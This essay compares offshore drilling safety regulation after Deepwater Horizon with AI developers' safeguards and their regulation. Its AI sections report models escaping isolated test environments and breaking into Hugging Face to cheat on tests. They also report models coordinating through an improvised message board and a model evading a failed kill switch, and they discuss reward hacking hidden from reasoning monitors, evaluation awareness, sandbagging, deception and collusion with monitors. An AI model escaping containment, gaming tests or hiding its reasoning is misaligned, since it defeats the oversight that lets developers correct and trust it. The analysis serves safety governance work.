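Britain, Norway and Australia put more of the burden of proof on the operator. The operator must identify the equipment and tasks that could prevent or cause a major accident, define how well each must perform, and show that it has controlled the risks. British regulators expect companies to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", roughly the point where further precautions would cost far more than they are worth.

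All three countries also require someone independent to verify the critical barriers. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the verifier should be outside the management system that runs the equipment and should not have set the standard for it. In Britain, a written scheme sets out what the verifier will examine and how often. Such a scheme would probably have been useful on the Deepwater Horizon, where Transocean had arranged only a one-off assessment.

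The American reforms adopted part of this approach. By 2014 a third party had to verify that the blind shear ram could cut the pipe and that the preventer suited the rig and the well. The Board wanted similar checks on other critical equipment, such as fire and gas detectors, emergency shutdown systems and the diverters that send gas away from a rig.

Independent verification has its own conflict of interest because the company appoints and pays the verifier, who may feel pressure to accept existing equipment that would be expensive to change. The Board warned that without an active regulator, verification could become a "useless requirement" in which one company pays another to call it safe. The Board also noted that BP and Transocean worked under these foreign systems but had not voluntarily applied the same discipline to critical equipment at Macondo.

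The foreign systems have not eliminated serious failures either. The Sedco 711 near miss happened in the North Sea under the British system. In August 2009 the Montara well off Australia blew out after its cement failed, and oil ran into the Timor Sea for about ten weeks. A separate authority oversaw the design of that well, so Montara is a poor test of the safety regulator's approach, but it does show that verification protects only the barriers it covers.

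### The well control rule from 2016 to 2026

BSEE combined and tightened its requirements for blowout preventers, well design, cementing and monitoring in the Well Control Rule of April 2016. According to Hart Energy's *US Releases Proposed BOP Well Control Rules*, the draft called for two shear rams, real-time monitoring of deepwater drilling and third-party reviews of how owners maintained and repaired their preventers. A second shear ram helps if the first has a mechanical fault, but a bent pipe running through both could make them fail together.

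The oil industry wanted the government to require no more than API's standard for blowout preventers. In a letter quoted in *Rollback*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, industry associations called the additional requirements "unnecessary" and argued that they would "increase risks to operations". Some extra tests wear out equipment, and detailed rules can become outdated as equipment improves. But the companies that would have paid for the extra precautions had a financial interest in this argument, and API's standard recommended the deadman test that the Chemical Safety Board had criticised.

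The Board also had doubts about prescriptive rules, because it worried that regulators would correct the particular faults found at Macondo and neglect other dangers. But it wanted operators to prove that all their critical barriers worked, which would have given operators more work.

In 2017 President Trump ordered a review of the 2016 rule, and BSEE published a revised version in May 2019. It kept most of the rule but changed requirements for blowout preventers, cementing and real-time monitoring, among other things. By then, news reports had put the number of waivers from the 2016 rule at 1,700, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. Environmental groups sued in June 2019, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the 2016 rule.

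The Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) presented the revision as a way to remove "unnecessary regulatory burdens" while maintaining safety. Four years later, under President Biden, BSEE said the same revision had "weakened certain safety provisions", so the agency's technical judgement evidently depended in part on who was in office.

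The August 2023 version of the rule required that blowout preventers always be able to close and seal the well against the highest pressure expected at the surface. It also required operators to send equipment failure data to both BSEE and a designated third party, and to submit the qualifications of independent checkers when they applied for permits, according to gCaptain's *Biden Administration Tightens Obama Era Offshore Drilling Safety Rules Relaxed by Trump*. The new rule did not fully reverse the 2019 changes. BSEE kept the 21-day interval between required preventer inspections, which had previously been 14 days (Insurance Journal, 2023).

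After returning to office in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove rules that placed undue burdens on energy production. In February 2026 BSEE proposed three changes to the 2023 rule, set out in the Federal Register (2026):

- Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a preventer failure. They would then have another 120 days to finish.
- They would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if it had designated a third party to receive them.
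- They would keep the qualifications of independent checkers on file and show them to BSEE only on request.

BSEE argued that the extra 30 days would avoid bringing equipment to the surface too early, and that it could still see the failure data and check qualifications when necessary. None of the changes alters what the preventer must do. But the longer an investigation takes, the longer other rigs can use equipment with the same undiscovered fault, and BSEE would be less likely to notice an unsuitable checker if it had to ask for the paperwork first.

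BSEE's contractor estimated the savings at $43,441 a year for the whole industry, slightly more than BP was spending on Macondo every hour. Comments closed on 25 March 2026, and as of early December BSEE does not appear to have issued a final version, so the 2023 requirements would still be in force. An August proposal, also in the Federal Register, would change the real-time monitoring requirements for blowout preventers in the Arctic.

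### One agency again

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ended the separation between leasing and safety by merging BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, kept revenue collection in a separate office and left the existing safety rules in force. It gave the new agency's director nine months to finalise the structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement.

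The department argued that the two bureaus had duplicate management and computer systems, and that merging them would let it use its experts better. It also argued that the main cause of the Deepwater Horizon disaster was companies' operational failures, not the organisation of the MMS. The second argument is broadly consistent with the investigations, but the MMS's structure could still have left it too weak to catch the companies' mistakes.

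Industry reaction to the merger was largely positive, according to Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*. Several leading Democrats asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) quotes their concern that the department was "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight". *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of the pre-2010 regulatory system had also warned of the risks to oversight.

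The merger restores only part of the old conflict, because the new agency does not collect revenue. But its director is responsible for both leasing more seabed and enforcing rules that may slow drilling. The order also lists "energy dominance" among the priorities the merger should advance. Much will depend on whether safety staff can stop work without approval from colleagues whose job is to promote development, and it is too early to know.

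### What the accident figures can prove

The Gulf has not had another blowout on Macondo's scale, but smaller losses of well control continued after the first reforms. BSEE reported eight for 2013 and seven for 2014 when it issued the 2016 rule, about the same annual rate as before the Deepwater Horizon accident. One of those in 2013 was a blowout that set a rig on fire.

These figures are some evidence that the early reforms did not quickly make wells much safer. They cannot show that the reforms failed, because the number of incidents also depends on how many wells companies drill, how difficult the wells are and how reliably operators report problems. The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. If the true average stayed at seven incidents a year, about one year in 12 would still have three or fewer.

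The absence of another disaster is similarly hard to interpret. In the earlier invented example, all four barriers failed on one well in 109 when they were linked and one in 10,000 when they were independent. About 325 wells without a disaster would rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence. Confirming that the risk was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 wells, and the equipment, the rules and the companies would all have changed by the time that many had been drilled.

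The official count also leaves out most of the data needed to measure dependence between barriers. A loss of well control means an uncontrolled flow, so a kick that the crew shuts in does not count, even if the cement and the pressure test had both failed. The reports on blowout preventer failures are more useful because operators must report any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting its specification, even if it did not lead to an accident. But these reports cover only the preventer, so they cannot show how often a faulty one was on a well with bad cement or an inattentive crew.

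## Do the safeguards of one AI developer share a common cause of failure?

BP, Transocean, Halliburton and a federal regulator each controlled some of the barriers at Macondo, but an AI developer controls nearly all of its own safeguards. It trains, tests and monitors its models and decides when to stop them, while competing with rivals to release better ones. If that competition leads it to cut corners, several safeguards could weaken at once.

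Events in 2026 showed that AI safeguards can fail together, and developers have said openly that they can fall behind competitors if they hold back. So far there is little evidence that this competition caused the failures.

### What the safeguards do and who controls them

A safeguard, here, is any measure a developer uses to prevent harm from a model. The main ones have rough equivalents on a well:

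| Safeguard | What it does | Nearest equivalent at Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Makes the model less inclined to cause harm | The cement |
| Isolation | Keeps a model in development away from the internet and other systems | The heavy mud |
| Testing before release | Checks what the model can do and whether the training worked | The negative pressure test |
| Monitoring in use | Detects harmful behaviour | The crew's watch for kicks |
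| Means to halt | Stops the model after a warning | The blowout preventer |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company combines such safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while still developing a model, because it does not yet trust safety training alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. From then on, OpenAI depends more on safety training, monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions.

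Taking a model out of isolation is a little like replacing the mud in a well with seawater. In both cases, the company gives up a strong general protection and has to rely on a barrier it cannot inspect directly. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model leaves isolation.

The developer sets the budget and deadline for every safeguard in the table. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top managers can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The same managers also control spending and the release schedule. At Macondo, the power to rush work was more divided, since BP's wells team could skip a cement log but did not control Transocean's maintenance.

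Outsiders provide some checks. OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before public release, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing. But testing before public release comes late, and it would not cover a research model that the company never planned to release. Such a model was mainly responsible for OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026.

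### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Safeguards can also fail together because they work in similar ways. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined this possibility for alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. They chose seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.
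- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does some or all of the rating, following rules that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up performing better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
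- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then listed seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. In the first, developers will not or cannot accept the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance they give up to make a system safe. In the second, a model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly. In the third, deception, a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. The fourth is collusion between AI systems.

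The fifth condition, emergent misalignment, was discovered recently, when researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and the models began to misbehave in unrelated areas. The sixth is that judging work is about as hard as doing it, which undermines any technique that relies on feedback. The last is that a model behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations.

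The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts on whether each technique is prone to each failure.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden ability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work that is hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
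| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

The first three techniques are cheap and share five failure modes, and two of them also share a sixth. Dung and Mai attribute this to the standard method of building a model that all three rely on, in which the developer trains the model on a huge body of text, then on examples of good answers, then with feedback. The two expensive techniques depart from this method and avoid most of these failures.

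Pressure to cut costs could therefore make safeguards fail together even if nobody does their job badly. Dung and Mai think private developers are unlikely to accept a high safety tax because they might fall behind. A developer in a hurry would pick the techniques with a low safety tax, and combining all three would add little protection against the five failure conditions they share. At Macondo, by contrast, the worry is that pressure made people weaken barriers they already had.

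Representation engineering is an exception to the pattern. Dung and Mai call it a low-cost procedure, though they later describe its safety tax as moderate, and they judge it prone to only two of the seven failures. So low cost alone does not make techniques fail alike. The first three share a training method that depends on feedback, and a developer with little time could still add a different kind of technique. Dung and Mai suggest combining representation engineering with debate, which would leave bad generalisation as the only failure that clearly affects both.

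The evidence from the expensive techniques is also weaker than the table suggests. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in their text that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes, and the cheap techniques RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share three of them. Scientist AI would then be the only expensive technique that clearly fails differently from the cheap ones, and it is still a proposal.

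Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. A "yes" in the table means only that failure is a real possibility. Two techniques could share every failure mode even if one fails far more often than the other, so the number of shared modes does not measure how strongly their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety tests and governance. The equivalent for a well would be comparing seven cement recipes without asking whether the pressure test or the blowout preventer would fail along with the cement.

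Experiments provide some evidence of a shared technical cause within safety training. A Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models found that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seemed to come from the first two stages of training, with later stages adding little. A mistake in those stages could therefore affect many properties at once. The team did not want to extend the finding to other companies' models, and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

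### When training interferes with monitoring

A mistake in one safeguard can also damage another. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. Cheating is much easier to catch when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind at Google. Developers train models partly by rewarding success at tasks, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work.

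According to Google's full report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

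Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood counted this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic.

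These cases resemble the physical links at Macondo, such as the pipe rams that may have buckled the drill pipe. An attempt to improve a model's behaviour made its misbehaviour harder to see. A developer that looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training was working. Neither case is evidence of schedule pressure. Redwood blamed Anthropic's processes, a diagnosis about as broad as the Chief Counsel's "poor management". Inadequate processes might result from rushed work, but also from inexperience or carelessness.

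### The escape of July 2026

OpenAI's incident in the summer of 2026 is the closest parallel to Macondo, because several safeguards failed in sequence. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into parts of the company's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were mostly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their test.

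Safety training was the first safeguard to fail. OpenAI's researchers reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during the run and that training had then reinforced it. The test made matters worse because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the models rarely gave up. Most of the tasks the models discussed with one another were among those 198.

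Isolation failed next, and OpenAI was slow to understand the warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people leading the response to an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June. While repairing the service that the models had misused, OpenAI's security team happened to wipe the message board. The company restarted its tests, and by 8 July the models had built another board.

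Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own models were responsible. It has since conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

For the test, OpenAI had turned down the safeguards it puts on its released models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company's view, based on testing after the event, that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, a single decision removed several layers of protection, and that decision was a common cause in the strict sense.

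The decision had a technical reason: developers test a model with fewer safeguards to learn what it can do when nothing holds it back. A negative pressure test follows the same logic, but the crew at Macondo could have restored the pressure during the test. OpenAI relied on isolation, which the models had already got through once.

Like the men who accepted the pressure test, OpenAI went ahead too soon. It repaired a faulty service and resumed testing before it understood how the models had been using the service.

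OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to four patterns: cheating, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt one another's goals. None of these is related to deadlines. Testing may have resumed quickly to save time, but a belief that the repair had worked would explain it equally well.

The company that had the accident wrote the fullest account of it, as BP did after Deepwater Horizon. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood, separately investigated why the models had misbehaved. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) nevertheless called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

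Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during similar tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide this. The false briefing may have linked the two failures, because a model that believes its targets are simulated has less reason to be careful. Anthropic did not identify schedule pressure as the cause in these cases either.

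By mid-August every major AI developer had reported a security incident of some kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When several companies have similar accidents within a few months, the cause is less likely to be one company's deadline. Models had become much better at hacking, which strained every developer's isolation and monitoring at the same time. The weak rock at Macondo put a comparable strain on the well's barriers. The comparison is imperfect because developers, unlike drillers, create the conditions they work in, and they push ahead so fast partly because of competition.

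### Decisions that may have weakened safeguards

For each risky decision at Macondo, the Chief Counsel's team asked whether a safer alternative existed, whether the choice saved time, and who made it. The same questions can be asked about decisions AI developers made in 2025 and 2026. The entries on alternatives and time are inferences, because no official investigation has classified these decisions this way.

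| Decision | Safeguard affected | Safer alternative | Did it save time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card (2025) | Outside scrutiny of testing | Publish both together | Probably | Google |
| Releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report (2025) | Outside scrutiny of testing | Publish a report | Probably | OpenAI |
| Withdrawing a commitment to pause training (February 2026) | Means to halt | Keep the commitment | Not yet, but it could avoid a future delay | Anthropic |
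| Testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards (July 2026) | Several at once | Strengthen isolation first | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Restarting those tests after the outage (July 2026) | Isolation | Find out first what the models had been doing | Yes | OpenAI |

The first two decisions concern what the public could check. A model card describes a model's abilities, its limits and the results of its safety tests. Google had promised governments that it would publish such information, but Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a card. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release, so the company may have delayed only the publication of the card. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it did not publish a report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", although the company also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o.

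Anthropic's decision is more directly about competition. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Its explanation was about what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place.

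OpenAI made a related argument in November 2026, when it proposed common limits for all developers. It argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both companies benefit from this argument, since it excuses the other company's weaker promise and makes OpenAI's pause look more generous. But the incentive they describe is plausible, and both have acted as if they take it seriously.

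Competitive pressure exists, and it probably affected a safeguard at Anthropic, but the table does not show that it weakened several safeguards at one developer. Three companies made the five decisions over more than a year. OpenAI made three of them, but it gave a different reason for leaving out the GPT-4.1 report than for reducing safeguards in its tests, and neither reason was a lack of time.

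The table also has the same bias as the Chief Counsel's list, because it leaves out occasions when a developer accepted a delay. The evidence is thinner than it was for Macondo, where investigators had e-mails from before the blowout, sworn testimony and the daily cost of the rig. For the AI developers, it consists mostly of what the companies chose to publish and what journalists found out.

### Pauses, profits and cheap tests

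OpenAI twice stopped work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue. In August 2026 it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next major model, Astra, and kept certain larger runs on hold for longer. OpenAI later confirmed this. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

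The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

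OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that competitive pressure does not always keep a company from pausing. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would pause without an accident, since both followed an escape. Caution prompted by an accident may fade, as it did at Macondo in the weeks after the March kick.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a better example of precaution. Early in August, the company slowed the model's release because of what it might be able to do, although Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

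Safety work can also make money. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF makes models more helpful and stops them from insulting people, so companies would pay for it even if they did not care about catastrophes. That incentive supports only the kinds of safety that customers notice. BP also had a commercial reason to want good cement, but its engineers thought of a bad cement job mainly as a repair expense.

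Testing is often much cheaper for software than for a well. A developer can run the same test on a model thousands of times without wearing anything out, whereas that many tests would wear out a blind shear ram. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models continually try to break out of its isolated research systems. But if those models share a blind spot with the model under development, they may all miss the same way out.

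OpenAI also rebuilt its system for halting research models after September. One central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researchers built a stop function into their programs. If the central system itself breaks down, the models' output also stops, which makes it safer in this respect than the Deepwater Horizon's deadman.

### Where the comparison with a well breaks down

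A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, unlike oil and gas in a pressure test. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", that is, a model noticing a test or choosing to do worse than it could. During the July incident, OpenAI's models reasoned about how the test would score them. Some already had the right answer but went on attacking Hugging Face for days, because they wrongly believed the scoring also required them to have found the answer in the intended way.

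If safety training produces a model that only pretends to be safe, the same pretence could also get it through the tests and past the monitors. A well's safeguards are not linked in this way; the bad cement at Macondo, for example, could not make the pressure gauge read zero.

Models can also spread a failure from one place to another. In July about 1,200 copies were working in separate, isolated environments, according to Jackson and Ford, and around 700 took part in the attack. The environments shared a service for installing software, so they were less independent as barriers than they might have looked. Once a few copies had found a way through the service, they told the others.

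Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, partly because there is too much activity for people to read. OpenAI combines AI agents with human reviewers to look for misuse of its released models. An AI monitor can work faster than any mudlogger, but if it comes from the same training process as the model it watches, it may have the same faults. Dung and Mai list collusion between monitor and model as a separate danger.

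A good result is also harder to define for an AI safety test than for a well's pressure test. The drillers could have calculated in advance how much fluid a sound well would release during the test. Researchers still don't understand well why only some of what a model learns in training generalizes to new situations, so they have no comparable formula for how a safe model should behave outside its tests.

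## What would make an AI developer's safeguards less dependent on its schedule?

A developer's safeguards depend on its schedule as long as the people who set the release date also decide how much checking is enough. Several remedies would take part of that decision away from them or reduce the pressure to hurry. The offshore record suggests four questions to ask about each one:

- Who pays the checker? BP's contractors mostly deferred to the company that was paying them.
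- Who sees the raw results? One of Halliburton's cement samples failed a test on 13 April, and BP never received the result.
- Who can stop the work? BP did not require anyone ashore to approve the pressure test before the crew removed the mud.
- Does a failure in one safeguard trigger a check of the others? BP did not reconsider the cement log after the trouble with the float valves.

The last question matters because failures with a shared cause tend to occur together, so one failed safeguard is a reason to suspect the others.

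### Reviews inside the company

At BP, specialists from outside the team stopped reviewing the well once drilling began. OpenAI's reviews continue for longer, and a model has to pass one before staff use it for real work and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, these reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

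OpenAI employees prepare these reviews, and the company's top managers make the decisions under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the committee as independent of management, with authority to delay a release. But the company's leaders brief the committee on the test results, so it relies on managers for the evidence it would need to overrule them.

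The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, The Decoder reported. One argument for this is that withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once a rival offers it freely. But one developer's shortcut could then give OpenAI a reason to relax several safeguards at once. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

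Internal checks can stop a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be. But it came in the same month as the company's second escape, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have made the same choice in a quieter period.

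OpenAI also wants developers to write down why a training run is safe before they continue it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes the ideal as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. The company calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability makes AI models harder to analyse with the rigour applied to aircraft or nuclear plants. Even an imperfect safety case could require developers to consider the risks together, which BP did not require anyone to do at Macondo.

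British offshore operators have to make a similar argument about their rigs, but a regulator and an independent verifier then examine it. OpenAI would both write its safety case and be the main judge of it. Time pressure might lead a team to write a weak argument and managers to accept it.

The company's central halt system depends less on anyone's judgement. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every research job that runs a model. It removes most of the mechanical delay that slowed the response to the September escape, but it does not speed up the decision to intervene. The drillers at Macondo missed their last chance to close the well in time because they were still trying to explain the odd pressures.

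OpenAI automatically stops a training job if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, so nobody has to decide at that moment whether to stop. The stop works the same way whether the project is early or six weeks late, although managers can still change the rule that triggers it.

OpenAI also says it investigates every breach of a safeguard, even if the breach did no harm. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the internal advisory group settles any disagreement. BP did much less after the March kick. But an investigation of one breach may not include checking the other safeguards. After the July outage, such a check might have led OpenAI to look at what its models were doing before it restarted the tests.

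### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to protect its board from commercial pressure. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain from an early release than ordinary investors do. The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, which leaves public shareholders little power to demand faster growth.

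This arrangement addresses who pays the overseers, but it operates too far from daily decisions to catch a rushed test. The trustees can change who sits on the board, which is a slow way to stop a release, and the power to elect directors does not by itself give them raw safety test results. At Macondo, the most damaging decisions took hours or minutes, and the well site leaders did not even consult the BP vice president who was visiting the rig.

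The trust also protects more against pressure from shareholders than against pressure from competitors. It already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. A director who owned no stock could have found the company's argument about competitors as persuasive as a director who did.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so it does not depend on a developer's fees. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The Institute ran the tests itself, so it had the raw results. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability.

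The Institute cannot legally block a release, and GPT-6.2 Astra was already public when the Institute published this result. It may have shared its findings with OpenAI earlier, but OpenAI would still have decided what to do about them.

The United States also relies on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, the most capable ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer can skip this review, and has the strongest reason to when it is in a hurry. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. If every developer had to take such tests, a cautious one would not lose time to a rival by taking them.

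### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed broadly similar laws for AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), these two laws rely on developers' own assessments, while the Illinois law adds an annual independent audit from 2028.

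| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who sees the raw results | Who can stop a release on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The Institute, for its own tests | The developer |
| Illinois audit | The developer | The auditor, while the state receives a redacted report | The developer |
| California and New York laws | Neither law requires an audit | The developer | The developer |
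| EU AI Act | The developer assesses its own models, and the European Commission can run its own evaluation | The developer, and the Commission if it evaluates the model | The developer before release, and the Commission can act afterwards |

The European Commission has the strongest formal power in the table. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so this power is more useful for limiting damage than for slowing a rushed launch.

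The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains some good protections for an auditor's independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. An auditor checking this at BP in April 2010 would have found that John Guide, the head of the wells team, no longer knew what he was allowed to decide.

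The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means publishing a framework, following it and reporting honestly. The auditor does not judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, just as an offshore operator could pass with a poor hazard analysis.

The Act does not let the auditor or the state halt a release because a model is dangerous. A developer must file a disclosure statement to operate in Illinois, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first serious violation and $3 million for each repeat violation. One day of delay at Macondo cost BP about $1 million. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the audit rule covers, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

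All three laws may also miss important models, because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall outside the definition if his figure, like the legal count, includes later training as well as the original run.

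Another gap in the Illinois incident-reporting rules is that they leave out many near misses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most categories require a death, an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's July escape would probably count only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Offshore statistics similarly leave out kicks that a crew shuts in.

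The state will publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents once a year, starting by January 2029. That could be too slow to warn other developers, since only four months passed between the near miss in the North Sea and the blowout at Macondo.

Oversight by more governments does not automatically mean more independent checks. OpenAI wrote one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in both California and the EU. If the company has overlooked a danger, officials in both places will read an account that omits it, and they would need their own tests or employees willing to speak up to find it. The Illinois law helps employees speak up by protecting safety staff who take their concerns to the state.

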